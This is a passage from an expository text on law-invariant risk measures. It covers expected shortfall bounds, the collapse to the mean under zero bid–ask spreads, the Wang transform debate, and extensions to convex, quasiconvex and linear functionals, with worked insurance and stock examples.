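The closure of the dual set under rearrangement relies on the probability P assigns to every event. Shen and colleagues fix a smaller collection 𝒢 of events whose probabilities the manager trusts, and assume that P is atomless on 𝒢. Partial law invariance requires ρ(X) = ρ(Y) only when X and Y have the same distribution and both are determined by events in 𝒢.

In their example of the insurance portfolio and the stock, let L be the loss on the portfolio and S the loss on the stock. Under P, S has the same distribution as L and is independent of the trusted events. Let Q have density 2 with respect to P where S is 200, 1 where S is 50 and 0.9375 where S is 0, and let ρ be the larger of the expected losses under P and Q. Because this density is independent of the trusted events, Q gives them the same probabilities as P. So ρ(L) is 17.5, the expected loss under P,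 while ρ(S) is 27.5. ρ therefore adds a margin above the expected loss under P for S but not for L, and it is law-invariant for all losses that depend only on trusted events.

Shen and colleagues prove a counterpart of the rearrangement result for partially law-invariant measures with the Fatou property. If each density in the dual set is replaced with its conditional expectation given 𝒢, which keeps only the part that concerns trusted events, the resulting set, together with its limits, must be closed under rearrangement within 𝒢. The original densities are otherwise unrestricted outside 𝒢, so a manager can start from expected shortfall on the trusted losses and extend each of its dual measures to the remaining events in one or several ways.

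That freedom is too large for a formula in terms of expected shortfalls. To recover one, Shen and colleagues add a stronger requirement. Take a loss Z whose conditional expectation given 𝒢 is zero, and two trusted losses X and Y with the same distribution. Then ρ(Z + X) must equal ρ(Z + Y), so exchanging one trusted loss for the other makes no difference even in the presence of Z. Under this requirement,

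ρ(X) = sup { ∫ ES_p(E[X | 𝒢]) m(dp) + τ_m(X) }, with m running over a set of weightings.

The expected shortfalls apply only to the trusted part of the loss, E[X | 𝒢]. The adjustment τ_m(X) covers the rest and is zero for every trusted loss. If 𝒢 contains all events, then E[X | 𝒢] is X, the adjustment is zero, and the formula is Kusuoka's.

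## Why measured risk is never below the expected loss

The lower bound follows quickly from Kusuoka's formula. The average of the worst 1 − p share of outcomes is at least the average of all outcomes, so ES_p(X) ≥ E[X] at every level p. The same holds for any weighted average of expected shortfalls and for the largest of several such averages. But the formula relies on a good deal of duality theory that the bound does not need. A short averaging argument proves the bound directly from the axioms and shows which of them matter.

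### Averaging a loss over its rearrangements

Suppose first that there are n equally likely states, so that a loss X is a list of n amounts. Every permutation of the list has the same distribution as X. Over all n! permutations, each state receives each amount equally often, so the average of the permuted losses is the constant E[X]. Writing X_π for the loss permuted by π, we get

E[X] = ρ((1/n!) Σ X_π) ≤ (1/n!) Σ ρ(X_π) = ρ(X).

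The first equality holds because the measured risk of a constant is the constant itself. This follows from translation invariance and ρ(0) = 0, which positive homogeneity implies. The inequality follows from subadditivity and positive homogeneity, and the last equality follows from law invariance.

The argument needs only the n permutations that shift every amount along by the same number of states. For example, L could be 0 in sixteen of twenty equally likely states, 50 in three and 200 in one, with each of twenty firms holding a different shifted copy. The firms together lose 3 · 50 + 200 = 350 in every state, so a merged firm would need exactly 350 in capital. By subadditivity the separate requirements total at least 350, and by law invariance they are all equal, so each is at least 350/20 = 17.5, the expected loss.

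Under value at risk at level 0.8, each of the twenty firms has a requirement of zero, since VaR_0.8(L) = 0, although together they are certain to lose 350. Without law invariance, the firms' requirements can differ, and some can fall below the mean, as the expected value under Q did for L′. Translation invariance is also needed, because half the expected value has all the other properties but gives L only 8.75. Monotonicity is not needed when there are finitely many equally likely states. For example, the mean plus the standard deviation is not monotone but still respects the bound.

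On an atomless space, X can be written as q_X(U), with U uniform on (0, 1). For k = 0, 1, …, N − 1, let X_k = q_X(U + k/N), subtracting 1 from the argument when it passes 1. Each X_k has the distribution of X. In any given state, each of the N intervals of length 1/N contains one of the N arguments, so the average of the X_k is a Riemann sum for the integral of q_X, which is E[X]. Since q_X never decreases, the sum differs from the integral by at most (b − a)/N, where a and b are the smallest and largest values of X. The average is therefore at least E[X] − (b − a)/N in every state, and by monotonicity and translation invariance its measured risk is too. By coherence and law invariance, the measured risk of the average is at most ρ(X). Hence ρ(X) ≥ E[X] − (b − a)/N for every N, which gives ρ(X) ≥ E[X].

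The permutation argument that Jouini and colleagues used for the Fatou property gives the same result. Both arguments show that E[X] is a limit of averages of rearrangements of X, and so lies in the closed convex hull of those rearrangements. Jouini, Schachermayer and Touzi (2007) derive the lower bound from this fact in *Optimal risk sharing for law invariant monetary utility functions*. *Law-invariant functionals on general spaces of random variables* (2018) extends classical results of Ryff and Luxemburg to show that the hull consists of exactly the losses that X dominates in convex order, of which the constant E[X] is the least spread out.

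### The reference probability is always in the dual set

By the lower bound, the expected loss under P never exceeds ρ(X), which is the condition for P to belong to the dual set. If a supervisor takes the largest expected loss over several measures and the resulting rule is law-invariant, the supervisor has therefore taken P into account, even if P was not among those measures.

For example, suppose the list contains only the density with values 0.9375, 1 and 2 and all its rearrangements. The list then leaves out P, whose density is the constant 1. But averages of the rearranged densities come arbitrarily close to 1, for the same reason that averages of rearranged losses approach E[X]. So adding P to the list doesn't change the measured risk of any loss.

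If a loss is never negative and is positive with some probability, its expected value is positive, so any law-invariant coherent measure assigns it positive risk. A coherent measure that is not law-invariant can assign such a loss zero risk, for instance if every probability measure in its dual set gives probability zero to the event that the loss is positive.

### Equality at one loss

Now suppose the dual set contains some other measure as well, with a density Y that is not constant. By law invariance it contains all the rearrangements of Y, so ρ(X) is at least the integral of q_X q_Y. Multiplying out and using the fact that q_Y integrates to 1 gives

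∫ q_X(s) q_Y(s) ds − E[X] = ½ ∬ (q_X(s) − q_X(t))(q_Y(s) − q_Y(t)) ds dt,

with s and t both running from 0 to 1. The two brackets never have opposite signs, since both quantile functions are non-decreasing. If X is not constant either, both brackets are strictly positive when s is close enough to 1 and t close enough to 0, so the double integral is positive. Hence ρ(X) > E[X] for every non-constant X.

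So either the dual set contains only P, in which case ρ is the expected value, or ρ is strictly above the expected value at every non-constant loss. If a law-invariant coherent risk measure equals the expected loss for one non-constant loss, it therefore equals the expected loss for every loss. This argument relies on the dual set determining ρ, which it does because ρ automatically has the Fatou property for bounded losses on an atomless space.

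Expected shortfall makes a good check. Let B_p(X) be the average of the best p share of outcomes. Then E[X] = p · B_p(X) + (1 − p) · ES_p(X), and rearranging gives

ES_p(X) − E[X] = p · (ES_p(X) − B_p(X)).

For p strictly between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is zero only if the best and worst outcomes have the same average, which means that X is constant. For L at level 0.9, the best 90 percent of outcomes average 5/0.9, about 5.56, and 0.9 · (125 − 5.56) is 107.5, which is the difference between ES_0.9(L) of 125 and the mean of 17.5. At p = 0 the difference is zero for every loss. It can also be small when p is positive, since ES_0.01(L) is 17.68, only slightly above the mean.

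If an insurer uses ρ to set its prices, the expected payout of a contract lies between the prices at which the insurer would buy and sell it. Selling a contract that pays its holder X means taking on the loss X, so the insurer charges ρ(X). Buying the contract means taking on the loss −X, so the insurer will pay −ρ(−X). The bid–ask spread is therefore ρ(X) + ρ(−X). Under ES_0.9, the insurer would sell a contract that pays L for 125 and pay nothing to buy it.

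Suppose ρ(−Z) = −ρ(Z) for some non-constant Z, so that the insurer buys and sells Z at the same price. The lower bound gives ρ(Z) ≥ E[Z] and ρ(−Z) ≥ −E[Z]. The left-hand sides add to zero, and so do the right-hand sides, so both inequalities are equalities. Since Z is non-constant, ρ(Z) = E[Z] implies that ρ is the expected value everywhere. This is the simplest case of the result known in the literature as the collapse to the mean.

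Bellini, Koch-Medina and colleagues (2021) study both prices using rearrangements in *Law-invariant functionals that collapse to the mean*. For fixed X and Y, the values of E[X′Y] over all losses X′ with the same distribution as X form a closed interval, which is a single point only if X or Y is constant. For L and the density with values 0.9375, 1 and 2, the interval runs from 16.41 to 27.5. Its endpoints are the prices at which an insurer would buy and sell L if it measured risk with this density and its rearrangements, and the expected value of 17.5 lies between them.

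Bellini and colleagues also show that, apart from the expected value, no measure in this class accepts both a non-zero position and its opposite. If ρ(Z) and ρ(−Z) were both zero or less, subadditivity would make them both exactly zero, and Z would have no spread. The expected value accepts both sides of a fair bet of a million on a coin toss, requiring no capital for either.

### One rule for insurance and financial prices

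The collapse entered the literature through a dispute about pricing. In 1997 Shaun Wang, Virginia Young and Harry Panjer proposed axioms for insurance prices, law invariance among them, and derived prices of the distortion type. They suggested at the end of their paper that such rules might also price financial derivatives. Wang (2002), in *A universal framework for pricing financial and insurance risks*, set out to price all kinds of assets and liabilities this way, "whether traded or underwritten, in finance or insurance". The proposed distortion function, now usually called the Wang transform, is

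g(t) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(t) + λ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and λ is a number that Wang calls the market price of risk. With λ = 0.3, the insurer sells L for about 28.1 and buys it for about 10.2. The first price contains a safety loading of 10.6, meaning the amount by which the premium exceeds the expected payment.

Castagnoli, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2004), in *Choquet insurance pricing*, replied that under a rule of this kind, where prices depend only on distributions under an atomless P, a single risky asset without a bid–ask spread removes the spread from every other asset, and all prices become expected values. They noted that similar reasoning applies to law-invariant coherent risk measures. Liebrich (2026), in *A unifying perspective on the collapse to the mean for law-invariant functionals*, points out that an insurer that charges the expected value receives no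 safety loading.

Suppose the interest rate is zero and a stock trades at 100 with no spread. Next year it will be worth 120 or 90 with equal probability, so its expected value is 105, and the difference of 5 is what investors earn on average for bearing the risk. Under a law-invariant coherent rule, the selling price of the stock's payoff is at least 105, so the rule cannot reproduce the market price. If the stock traded at 105, the rule could match that price only if it were the expected value. Most stocks earn a premium over cash, and for those stocks no rule of this type can match both the buying and selling prices.

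Prices in the same market violate law invariance. A contract that pays 1 if the stock rises costs 100/30 − 3 = 1/3, because holding 1/30 of a share and borrowing 3 gives the same payoff. The contract that pays 1 if the stock falls must then cost 2/3, since the two together pay 1 for certain. Each contract pays with probability 1/2, so their payoffs have the same distribution but different prices.

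To see why one asset is enough, suppose that a contract paying 1 on an event A with 0 < P(A) < 1 has no spread. Then the largest and smallest probabilities that measures in the dual set give to A are equal, so all these measures give A the same probability. By law invariance, they also give this probability to every other event that is as likely as A under P. If we replace a piece B of A with a piece C from outside A that is equally likely under P, the event's probability therefore stays the same under every Q in the dual set, so Q(B) = Q(C). Since the pieces were arbitrary, every Q gives equal probabilities to events that are equally likely under P, and P is the only probability measure that does this.

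Bellini and colleagues extend the exchange to any non-constant Z. If Z has no spread, neither does any asset with the same distribution, and under a coherent rule neither do portfolios of these assets. Together with cash, these portfolios approximate every payoff. Castagnoli and colleagues found that without law invariance the traded asset must meet a much stronger condition, that of being fully revealing, which roughly means that its holder can infer from its value which state has occurred.

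A defender of the transform can choose λ separately for each asset. Wang allows for this, since λ can be inferred from a distribution as well as applied to one. In the small market, λ = −0.43 gives the correct price of 1/3 for the contract on a rise, and λ = 0.43 gives the correct price of 2/3 for the contract on a fall. But two payoffs with the same distribution now have different prices, so the method is no longer a single law-invariant rule. Pelsser's *On the Applicability of the Wang Transform for Pricing Financial Risks* rejects the transform for a different reason, which is that for general price processes its prices disagree with those that rule out riskless profits.

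The original reply had a gap because Castagnoli and colleagues proved their theorem for bounded payoffs, while Wang's framework includes unbounded ones. Bellini and colleagues closed the gap by proving the collapse on much larger spaces of payoffs.

One might still object that real spreads are small but not zero. For law-invariant coherent rules, a small spread does most of the damage anyway. Let Z pay 1 if a fair coin lands heads, and let s be its spread, so that ρ(Z) = 1/2 + s/2. Since ES_p(Z) is at least 1/2 + p/2, every weighting in Kusuoka's formula has an average level p of at most s. The identity for expected shortfall shows that ES_p(X) − E[X] is at most p times the range b − a of X. Therefore

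ρ(X) − E[X] ≤ s · (b − a) for every loss X.

With a spread of 0.001 on the coin contract, the loading on L can be at most 0.2, on an expected payment of 17.5. For rare losses, the limit is much weaker relative to the expected payment. Under the rule that puts weight 0.999 on the expected value and 0.001 on the worst case, a contract that pays 1 with probability 0.0005 could cost about 0.0015, three times its expected payment. So in a nearly frictionless market, loadings on ordinary risks must be small, but the loading on catastrophe cover might still be large relative to its expected payment.

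Giving up law invariance for traded assets avoids the problem. *Insurance premia consistent with the market* (Castagnoli, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2002) shows that sublinear insurance prices which agree with the market are the largest expected payments over a family of risk-neutral probabilities. Under these probabilities, every traded asset's expected payoff equals its price. In the small market, a rise in the stock has probability 1/3 under all of them, but the probability of a flood may vary, say between 0.05 and 0.08. The stock then costs 100 whether it is bought or sold, while the insurer charges 0.08 for a contract paying 1 in a flood. If the flood has probability 0.05 under P, the premium consists of an expected payment of 0.05 and a loading of 0.03. Bellini and colleagues observe that later work on valuing insurance alongside traded assets often requires law invariance only for pure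 insurance risks, which is the same idea as trusting P on only some events.

### Spaces with atoms

The lower bound depends on having enough rearrangements of a loss, and a space with atoms may have none. On two states with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, two losses with the same distribution are identical, so every risk measure is law-invariant. Let ρ(X) be the average of the losses in the two states, which is the expected value under the probabilities (1/2, 1/2). This ρ is coherent, but a loss of 1 in the second state and 0 in the first has measured risk 1/2, below its expected value of 2/3. The collapse to the expected value also fails, because ρ(−X) = −ρ(X) for every loss while ρ is not the expected value under P.

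Strictness can fail even where the lower bound holds. On the same two states, the larger of the expected values under P and under (1/2, 1/2) is a risk measure that is never below the expected loss. A loss of 1 in the second state has measured risk 2/3, equal to its mean, but a loss of 1 in the first state has measured risk 1/2 and mean 1/3. The dual set contains a non-constant density, but no rearranged copy of it exists that would raise the measured risk of the loss in the second state.

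Pichler and Shapiro give a way to construct more examples like the earlier two-state one, which they credit to Pflug and Römisch. The risk measure averages the loss over all states that have one particular probability and leaves out the rest. It is law-invariant if no group of the chosen states has the same total probability as a group of the others. If the states have probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, for example, the measure can average over the first two. A loss of 1 that occurs only in the third state, with probability 0.6, then has a measured risk of zero.

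The lower bound also holds on finite spaces whose states are equally likely, since every permutation of the states preserves probabilities. Pichler and Shapiro prove that every law-invariant coherent measure on such a space is the restriction of one on an atomless space. They call measures with this property regular, and show that the regular measures are exactly those with a representation by expected shortfalls. A regular measure inherits the lower bound from its extension. The extension need not be unique, because a spectral function can change within an interval of length 1/n without affecting the measured risk of any loss on the n states.

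The average under (1/2, 1/2) has no such extension. Suppose we split the second state in two, giving three states of probability 1/3. A loss of 1 with probability 2/3 must still have a measured risk of 1/2. There are three such losses, each equal to 0 in a different state, and their sum is 2 in every state. Subadditivity would therefore require 2 ≤ 3 · 1/2, which is false. The rule is coherent only on the original two states, and adding the outcome of a coin toss to the model is enough to make it fail.

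*Kusuoka Representations of Coherent Risk Measures in General Probability Spaces* uses the extension condition to define a class of functionally coherent risk measures, which can be represented by expected shortfalls on any probability space. The class includes expected shortfall but excludes the (1/2, 1/2) average.

Jouini and colleagues assume an atomless space to avoid combinatorial problems that they consider economically irrelevant. This assumption seems fair for a bank whose positions depend on many uncertain quantities. It is less convincing for an analyst who works with a short list of scenarios of unequal probability, where a rule can satisfy every axiom and still leave out the most likely scenario. If the analyst chooses the weightings first and then computes the expected shortfalls from the scenario probabilities, the measured risk is never below the expected loss on any list of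 scenarios.

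## When weaker assumptions still force the expected value

On an atomless space, a law-invariant coherent risk measure must be the expected value if it gives even one non-constant loss a zero bid–ask spread. The proof uses subadditivity and positive homogeneity, the two most criticized axioms. The result holds without either of them, provided the loss has no bid–ask spread however it is scaled. The risk measure must still have some aversion to dispersion and satisfy some continuity condition.

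### Convex risk measures and the size of a position

Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin extended the collapse to convex risk measures of bounded losses. If such a measure ρ is law-invariant and satisfies ρ(tZ) = tρ(Z) for one non-constant loss Z and every real number t, then ρ is the expected value.

Their penalty formula shows why. If a weighting m has a finite penalty v(m), then for every t > 0

tρ(Z) = ρ(tZ) ≥ t ∫ ES_p(Z) m(dp) − v(m).

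Dividing by t and letting t grow removes the penalty, so the average of ES_p(Z) under m is at most ρ(Z). In the same way, the average of ES_p(−Z) is at most −ρ(Z), so the average of ES_p(Z) + ES_p(−Z) is at most zero. But this sum is positive at every level above 0, so m must put all its weight on level 0, where ES_p is the expected value. The penalty of this one remaining weighting is zero because ρ(0) = 0.

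The single equation ρ(−Z) = −ρ(Z) implies the condition for all t if the measure is coherent, but not if it is only convex. Under a convex measure, small trades reveal very little about large ones. Under the entropic measure with γ = 0.01, an insurer sells one hundredth of L at a price equivalent to 17.60 for all of L and buys it at the equivalent of 17.40. This gap disappears as the share shrinks, yet the insurer sells all of L at 34.84 and buys it at 10.79. The spread on a contract that pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads is only 0.0025. Under a coherent rule, that spread would limit the loading on L to 0.5, but here the loading is 17.34. If the coin contract pays 10,000, the spread is about 9,861.

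The spread can be exactly zero for small positions. Let m be the smallest amount of cash for which the expected unpaid loss, E[max(X − m, 0)], is at most 20, and let ρ(X) = m + 20. This is a law-invariant convex risk measure with ρ(0) = 0, and it equals E[X] whenever the mean is at most 20 above the smallest possible loss. So ρ(L) = 17.5, which is the mean of L, but ρ(2L) = 95, while the mean of 2L is 35. The spread of L/10 is zero. Bellini and colleagues use a version that limits the expected unpaid loss to 1 and doesn't add the constant back, so a sure loss of 1 requires no capital.

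### How linearity spreads from one loss to the others

Bellini and colleagues also drop monotonicity and translation invariance, and allow unbounded losses with a finite mean. Their functional F assigns a number or infinity to each loss. They assume that F is convex and law-invariant, and that it is linear along a non-constant Z, meaning that F(tZ) = F(0) + at for some number a and every real t. They also assume that F is lower semicontinuous, so F(X) is at most the lower limit of F(Xₙ) when the losses Xₙ approach X. Here Xₙ approaches X if E[XₙY] tends to E[XY] for every Y in a fixed class of random variables that includes all bounded ones.

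The first step is to show that linearity along Z carries over to portfolios that contain Z, so that F(X + tZ) = F(X) + at. Liebrich's proof is short. The loss X + tZ is the limit of (1 − 1/n)X + (1/n)(ntZ), and by convexity the value of F at this mixture is at most (1 − 1/n)F(X) + (1/n)(F(0) + a·nt). As n grows, the bound tends to F(X) + at, so F(X + tZ) ≤ F(X) + at. Starting from X + tZ and subtracting tZ gives the reverse inequality. The proof needs linearity along Z for all t because it uses arbitrarily large multiples of Z.

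By law invariance, the same holds for every Z′ with the distribution of Z, with the same a. It therefore holds for all sums of multiples of such losses, which are the span of the rearrangements of Z. For Z = L, suppose we swap the amounts on the event that L is 200 and an equally likely part of the event that L is 0. The new loss differs from L by 200 on one event and by −200 on the other. Since F changes by the same amount for both losses, moving 200 from one event to an equally likely one leaves F unchanged. The same is true of any other amount.

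Bellini and colleagues show which losses the span can approximate arbitrarily closely. If it could not approximate some loss, there would be a non-zero Y with E[Z′Y] = 0 for every rearrangement Z′. These values can all be equal only if Z or Y is constant. Since Z is not constant, Y must be a constant y, and y · E[Z] = 0. If E[Z] is not zero, then y = 0, which contradicts Y being non-zero, so the span can approximate every loss. If E[Z] = 0, y can be any constant, and the span can approximate exactly the losses with mean zero.

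Lower semicontinuity carries linearity over to the limits. In the case E[Z] ≠ 0, F is linear on the whole space apart from the constant F(0), so F(X) = E[XY] + F(0) for some Y. Law invariance makes Y constant, and F is an affine function of the mean:

F(X) = b · E[X] + F(0).

If E[Z] = 0, it follows only that adding mean-zero risk does not change F, so F(X) = h(E[X]) for some convex function h. An insurer that charges max(E[X], 0), and so never pays a customer to take a contract, uses such a rule. It charges zero for every multiple of a fair bet, but the rule is not affine. Translation invariance rules out such cases. It requires h(x + c) = h(x) + c, so h(x) = x + h(0) and F(X) = E[X] + h(0), whatever the value of E[Z].

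The case E[Z] ≠ 0 applies when supervisors let firms keep their reserves in a risky asset. Take the stock from the earlier pricing example, which costs 100 and has an expected value of 105, and let ρ(X) be the amount a firm must invest in such shares to make X acceptable. A firm that already holds one share against X needs to invest 100 less, so ρ is linear along the value of the share. If ρ is also convex, law-invariant and lower semicontinuous, with ρ(0) = 0, then ρ(X) = (100/105) · E[X]. The requirement for L is 16.67, the expected loss discounted at the share's expected return. A supervisor who wants a margin for risk has to give up one of these properties, most naturally law invariance.

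### Quasiconvex functionals

A functional F is quasiconvex if F(λX + (1 − λ)Y) never exceeds the larger of F(X) and F(Y), for any λ between 0 and 1. This still expresses the idea that diversification does no harm. For translation-invariant functionals, quasiconvexity is the same as convexity, so it matters mainly to those who reject translation invariance, for example because interest rates are uncertain.

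Liebrich and Munari (2022) proved the collapse for this class in a follow-up to the work of Bellini and colleagues, subtitled *Beyond Convexity*. Their proof uses the set of losses with F(X) ≤ α, which is convex, closed and law-invariant. Suppose we can add any positive multiple of a non-constant, mean-zero Z to every loss in the set without leaving it. A closed convex set is the intersection of half-spaces, each given by an inequality E[XY] ≤ k. For the losses to stay in a half-space at every multiple of Z, we need E[ZY] ≤ 0. By law invariance this holds for all rearrangements of Z, so the integral of q_Z q_Y is at most zero. But if Y is not constant, this integral is greater than E[Z]E[Y] = 0. So every Y is constant, and whether a loss belongs to the set depends only on its mean.

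For a convex functional, it is enough that Z does no harm when added to a single loss at which F is finite, but a quasiconvex functional requires a harmless Z for every starting loss. Liebrich and Munari show why with an example that uses ρ(X) = ½E[X] + ½ES_0.5(X). They set F(X) = ρ(X) if ρ(X) is negative, and F(X) = ½ max(E[X], 0) otherwise. Let Z be 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3. Then F(tZ) = 0 for every t ≥ 0, so adding any amount of this fair bet to a loss of zero is harmless. But F does not depend only on the mean, since an even chance of losing 4 or gaining 6 has F = 0, while a certain gain of 1, which has the same mean, has F = −1.

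Exact linearity from a single starting point is not enough to force the expected value either. In a preprint of the same work, Liebrich and Munari take a loss U that is 4 or 0 with equal probability and find that F(tU) = t for every real t. A convex functional with this property would be an affine function of the mean.

### Why some aversion to spread is needed

Without any form of convexity, law invariance and linearity along one loss are not enough to force the expected value. Let Z be a loss that equals 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. VaR_0.9 is zero for every positive or negative multiple of Z, so it is linear along Z. It is also monotone, translation-invariant and positively homogeneous, but it is not a function of the mean.

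The midpoint between an insurer's selling and buying prices is another example. Under ES_0.9 these prices are 125 and 0 for L, so the midpoint is 62.5, far from the mean. Yet the midpoint rule is linear along every loss, because exchanging X for −X simply changes the sign. For unequal weights the collapse returns. Let F(X) = αρ(X) − (1 − α)ρ(−X), where ρ is a distortion risk measure with a concave distortion function. Then

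F(X) + F(−X) = (2α − 1)(ρ(X) + ρ(−X)).

If α is not ½ and F has no spread at at least one non-constant loss, then ρ has no spread there either, and both equal the expected value. Liebrich and Munari prove this result for a wider class of such mixtures, many of which are not convex.

They also cover what Mao and Wang call consistent risk measures. These are translation-invariant, assign zero to the zero loss and respect second-order stochastic dominance, but they need not be convex. One example is the smaller of two law-invariant coherent measures, which is the rule that results when a supervisor lets each firm choose between the two. This combined rule may penalise diversification, but if it gives one non-constant loss no spread at any scale, it is still the expected value.

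### A proof by comparison of spreads

Liebrich derives most of these results from consistency with convex order, which means that F(X) ≤ F(Y) whenever Y has the same mean as X and is more spread out. Law-invariant, lower semicontinuous quasiconvex functionals have this property, and so do consistent risk measures, but the mixtures with unequal weights generally do not. Together with lower semicontinuity, the property is enough for the collapse to the expected value.

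The proof rests on the fact that a sufficiently large fair bet is more spread out than any given loss with finitely many values. Let Z be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and compare L with 17.5 + tZ, which has the same mean. For levels p up to one half,

ES_p(L) = 17.5 + 17.5 · p/(1 − p) and ES_p(17.5 + tZ) = 17.5 + t · p/(1 − p),

so t ≥ 17.5 is enough. For higher levels, the expected shortfall of the bet is 17.5 + t, while that of L is at most 200, so t = 182.5 is enough at every level. L is therefore below an even chance of losing 200 or gaining 165 in convex order. For other losses and other fair bets the comparison is similar. At low levels the bet has the larger expected shortfall because its best outcome is better, and at higher levels because its bad outcomes are worse.

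Now suppose that F tolerates every multiple of this bet, so that F(17.5 + tZ) ≤ F(17.5) for all t ≥ 0. Then

F(17.5) ≤ F(L) ≤ F(17.5 + 182.5 · Z) ≤ F(17.5).

The first two inequalities follow from convex order and the last from the tolerance of Z. So F(L) = F(17.5), and F(L) depends only on the mean of L. If a loss X takes infinitely many values, Liebrich replaces it with its averages over the cells of a finite partition. These averages have the same mean as X and approach X as the partition becomes finer, so lower semicontinuity gives F(X) ≤ F(E[X]). Convex order gives the reverse inequality.

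The weakest assumption that forces F to depend only on the mean is that, for each constant c, some non-constant, mean-zero Z satisfies F(c + tZ) ≤ F(c) for all t ≥ 0. Z may differ between constants. Conversely, if F depends only on the mean, a single Z works for every constant and every starting loss, so all these versions of the condition are equivalent. Linearity along a non-constant Z from every starting loss is also equivalent to them. If that Z has a non-zero mean, F is again an affine function of the mean. If F is translation-invariant, checking c = 0 is enough. Liebrich also proves a version for preferences that need not be representable by a functional.

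### The dual condition

The dual condition concerns the supremum of E[XY] over all losses X with F(X) ≤ α, where α is a number and Y is a random variable. This supremum must be infinite for every nonconstant Y and every α that F assigns to some constant. For a coherent risk measure, the condition means that the dual set contains only P. For a convex functional, it means that only constant Y have a finite penalty.

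Every functional F that depends only on the mean satisfies the condition. If Y is not constant, there is a mean-zero Z with E[ZY] > 0. Adding tZ to a loss X leaves F unchanged, but E[(X + tZ)Y] grows without limit as t increases.

In the other direction, the dual condition provides losses of unlimited size with F(X) ≤ α, but these might point in many different directions. The collapse requires a single direction in which losses can grow forever. Liebrich obtains one by assuming quasi-star-shapedness: for every loss X, constant c and λ between 0 and 1,

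F(λX + (1 − λ)c) ≤ max{F(X), F(c)}.

This is quasiconvexity restricted to mixtures with constants. It lets us shrink the large losses to any chosen distance from a constant c while keeping F at or below α. Liebrich first averages the losses over two equally likely events, so that two numbers describe each loss. The shrunken losses then have a limiting direction, and taking Y ever closer to a constant controls the mean of that direction. The argument covers functionals that are neither quasiconvex nor translation-invariant, such as one that Liebrich constructs as the smaller of two certainty equivalents.

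For consistent risk measures, Liebrich and Munari report that the dual condition alone is not enough to force the expected value. For example, suppose a supervisor accepts all losses that are never positive. For each whole number n, the supervisor also accepts an even chance of losing n − √n or gaining n + √n, and everything at least as good in second-order dominance. Let ρ(X) be the least cash that makes X acceptable. If Y is not constant, we can place the losing outcomes where Y is large. Then E[XY] contains a term proportional to n, which eventually outweighs √n, so the dual condition holds. Yet a fair bet of 1 has measured risk 1 instead of 0, because any acceptable loss that can be positive has a mean of −1 or less. The rule is not quasi-star-shaped, since it accepts an even chance of losing 2 or gaining 6 but not half of that bet.

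### Fair bets on a large scale

Herdegen, Khan and Munari call a risk measure sensitive to large losses if any position that can lose money becomes unacceptable once it is scaled up enough. Liebrich points out that the collapse to the expected value is a failure of this property for mean-zero positions. Let ρ be translation-invariant, lower semicontinuous and consistent with convex order, with ρ(0) = 0. If ρ is not the expected value, then every non-constant mean-zero position has positive risk at some scale. If ρ is also star-shaped, meaning that ρ(λX) ≤ λρ(X) for λ between 0 and 1, the risk grows without bound as the position is scaled up.

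For example, under the rule with an allowance of 20, a fair coin toss for 10 has a measured risk of zero, whichever side the firm takes. For a stake t above 20, the measured risk is t − 20, so a toss for 100 requires capital of 80.

This does not cover bets with a positive expected gain. An even chance of losing 1 or gaining 3 has an ES_0.2 of −0.5, and multiplying the bet by a million gives −500,000, so it remains acceptable at any size. Under the entropic measure with γ = 0.01, multiplying the bet by a hundred already requires capital of 32.5. Someone who worries about very large positions therefore has reason to prefer the entropic measure, even though both measures avoid the collapse.

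### Continuity and the choice of space

Law-invariant convex risk measures of bounded losses automatically have the Fatou property, which is all the continuity that the collapse requires. For more general functionals, continuity must be assumed explicitly. Bellini and colleagues give the example of a functional that is 0 for discrete losses, which take at most countably many values, and infinite for all others. It is law-invariant, and it is convex because weighted averages of discrete losses are discrete. It is also 0 for every multiple of a loss that is 1 on some event and 0 otherwise. But it is infinite for a uniformly distributed loss, even though discrete losses approximate that loss as closely as we like.

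A coherent measure on a space of unbounded losses can fail in the same way. The earlier counterexample to the automatic Fatou property assigns every bounded loss its mean, so bounded losses have no spread, but it assigns 2 to an exponentially distributed loss with mean 1. Liebrich shows that for functionals consistent with convex order, the Fatou property is equivalent to the lower semicontinuity required for the collapse, so the counterexample lacks that lower semicontinuity.

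In *Do Law-Invariant Linear Functionals Collapse to the Mean?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2021) studied linear functionals that are continuous only in norm. A law-invariant linear functional assigns zero to every difference between two losses with the same distribution. If sums of such differences come arbitrarily close in norm to every mean-zero loss, then by continuity the functional is zero on all mean-zero losses, so it must be a multiple of the mean.

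For bounded losses, the weaker assumptions still force the expected value. If an event A has probability 1/m, we can divide the states into m equally likely events, one of which is A. A loss of 1 on A, minus its mean of 1/m, is then the average of the differences between a loss of 1 on A and a loss of 1 on each of these events. Chen and colleagues show that the same is true for unbounded losses if averages of rearrangements can make the tail small in norm. In the exponential example, the part of the loss above n has a norm of about 1 however large n is. But when n is large, we can place k copies of this part on events that do not overlap, and their average has norm at most 2/k. The same method works on nearly all classical spaces, including all Orlicz spaces and the spaces of losses with a finite moment of order p ≥ 1.

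It does not work in every space. Chen and colleagues construct a space in which the norm of X is the supremum over n of n2ⁿ times the contribution to E[|X|] from the largest 1/(2ⁿn!) share of the values of |X|. They define an unbounded loss Y with finite norm that takes the value n! with a probability of roughly 1/(2ⁿ(n + 1)!). Suppose that m differences Uᵢ − Vᵢ, where Uᵢ and Vᵢ are non-negative and have the same distribution, added up to nearly Y − E[Y]. On an event A where Y is large, the sum of the Uᵢ must exceed the sum of the Vᵢ by about Y. But each Vᵢ takes the values that Uᵢ takes on A with the same probability, perhaps on other states. Adding those states to A makes the event at most m + 1 times as likely and raises the total contribution of the Uᵢ by about the contribution of Y on A.

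Repeating the step k times multiplies the probability by at most (m + 1)ᵏ. If A is the event that Y equals n!, its probability is roughly 1/n of the share 1/(2ⁿn!) used in the norm. When n is large enough compared with (m + 1)ᵏ, the enlarged event still fits within that share. The sum of the Uᵢ would then have norm at least k/4 for every k, which is impossible. So the differences do not come close to Y − E[Y], and some law-invariant, positive linear functional on this space is not a multiple of the mean. On bounded losses it is still a multiple of the mean, so the exception concerns only extreme tails.

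## The same functionals as a rational agent's preferences

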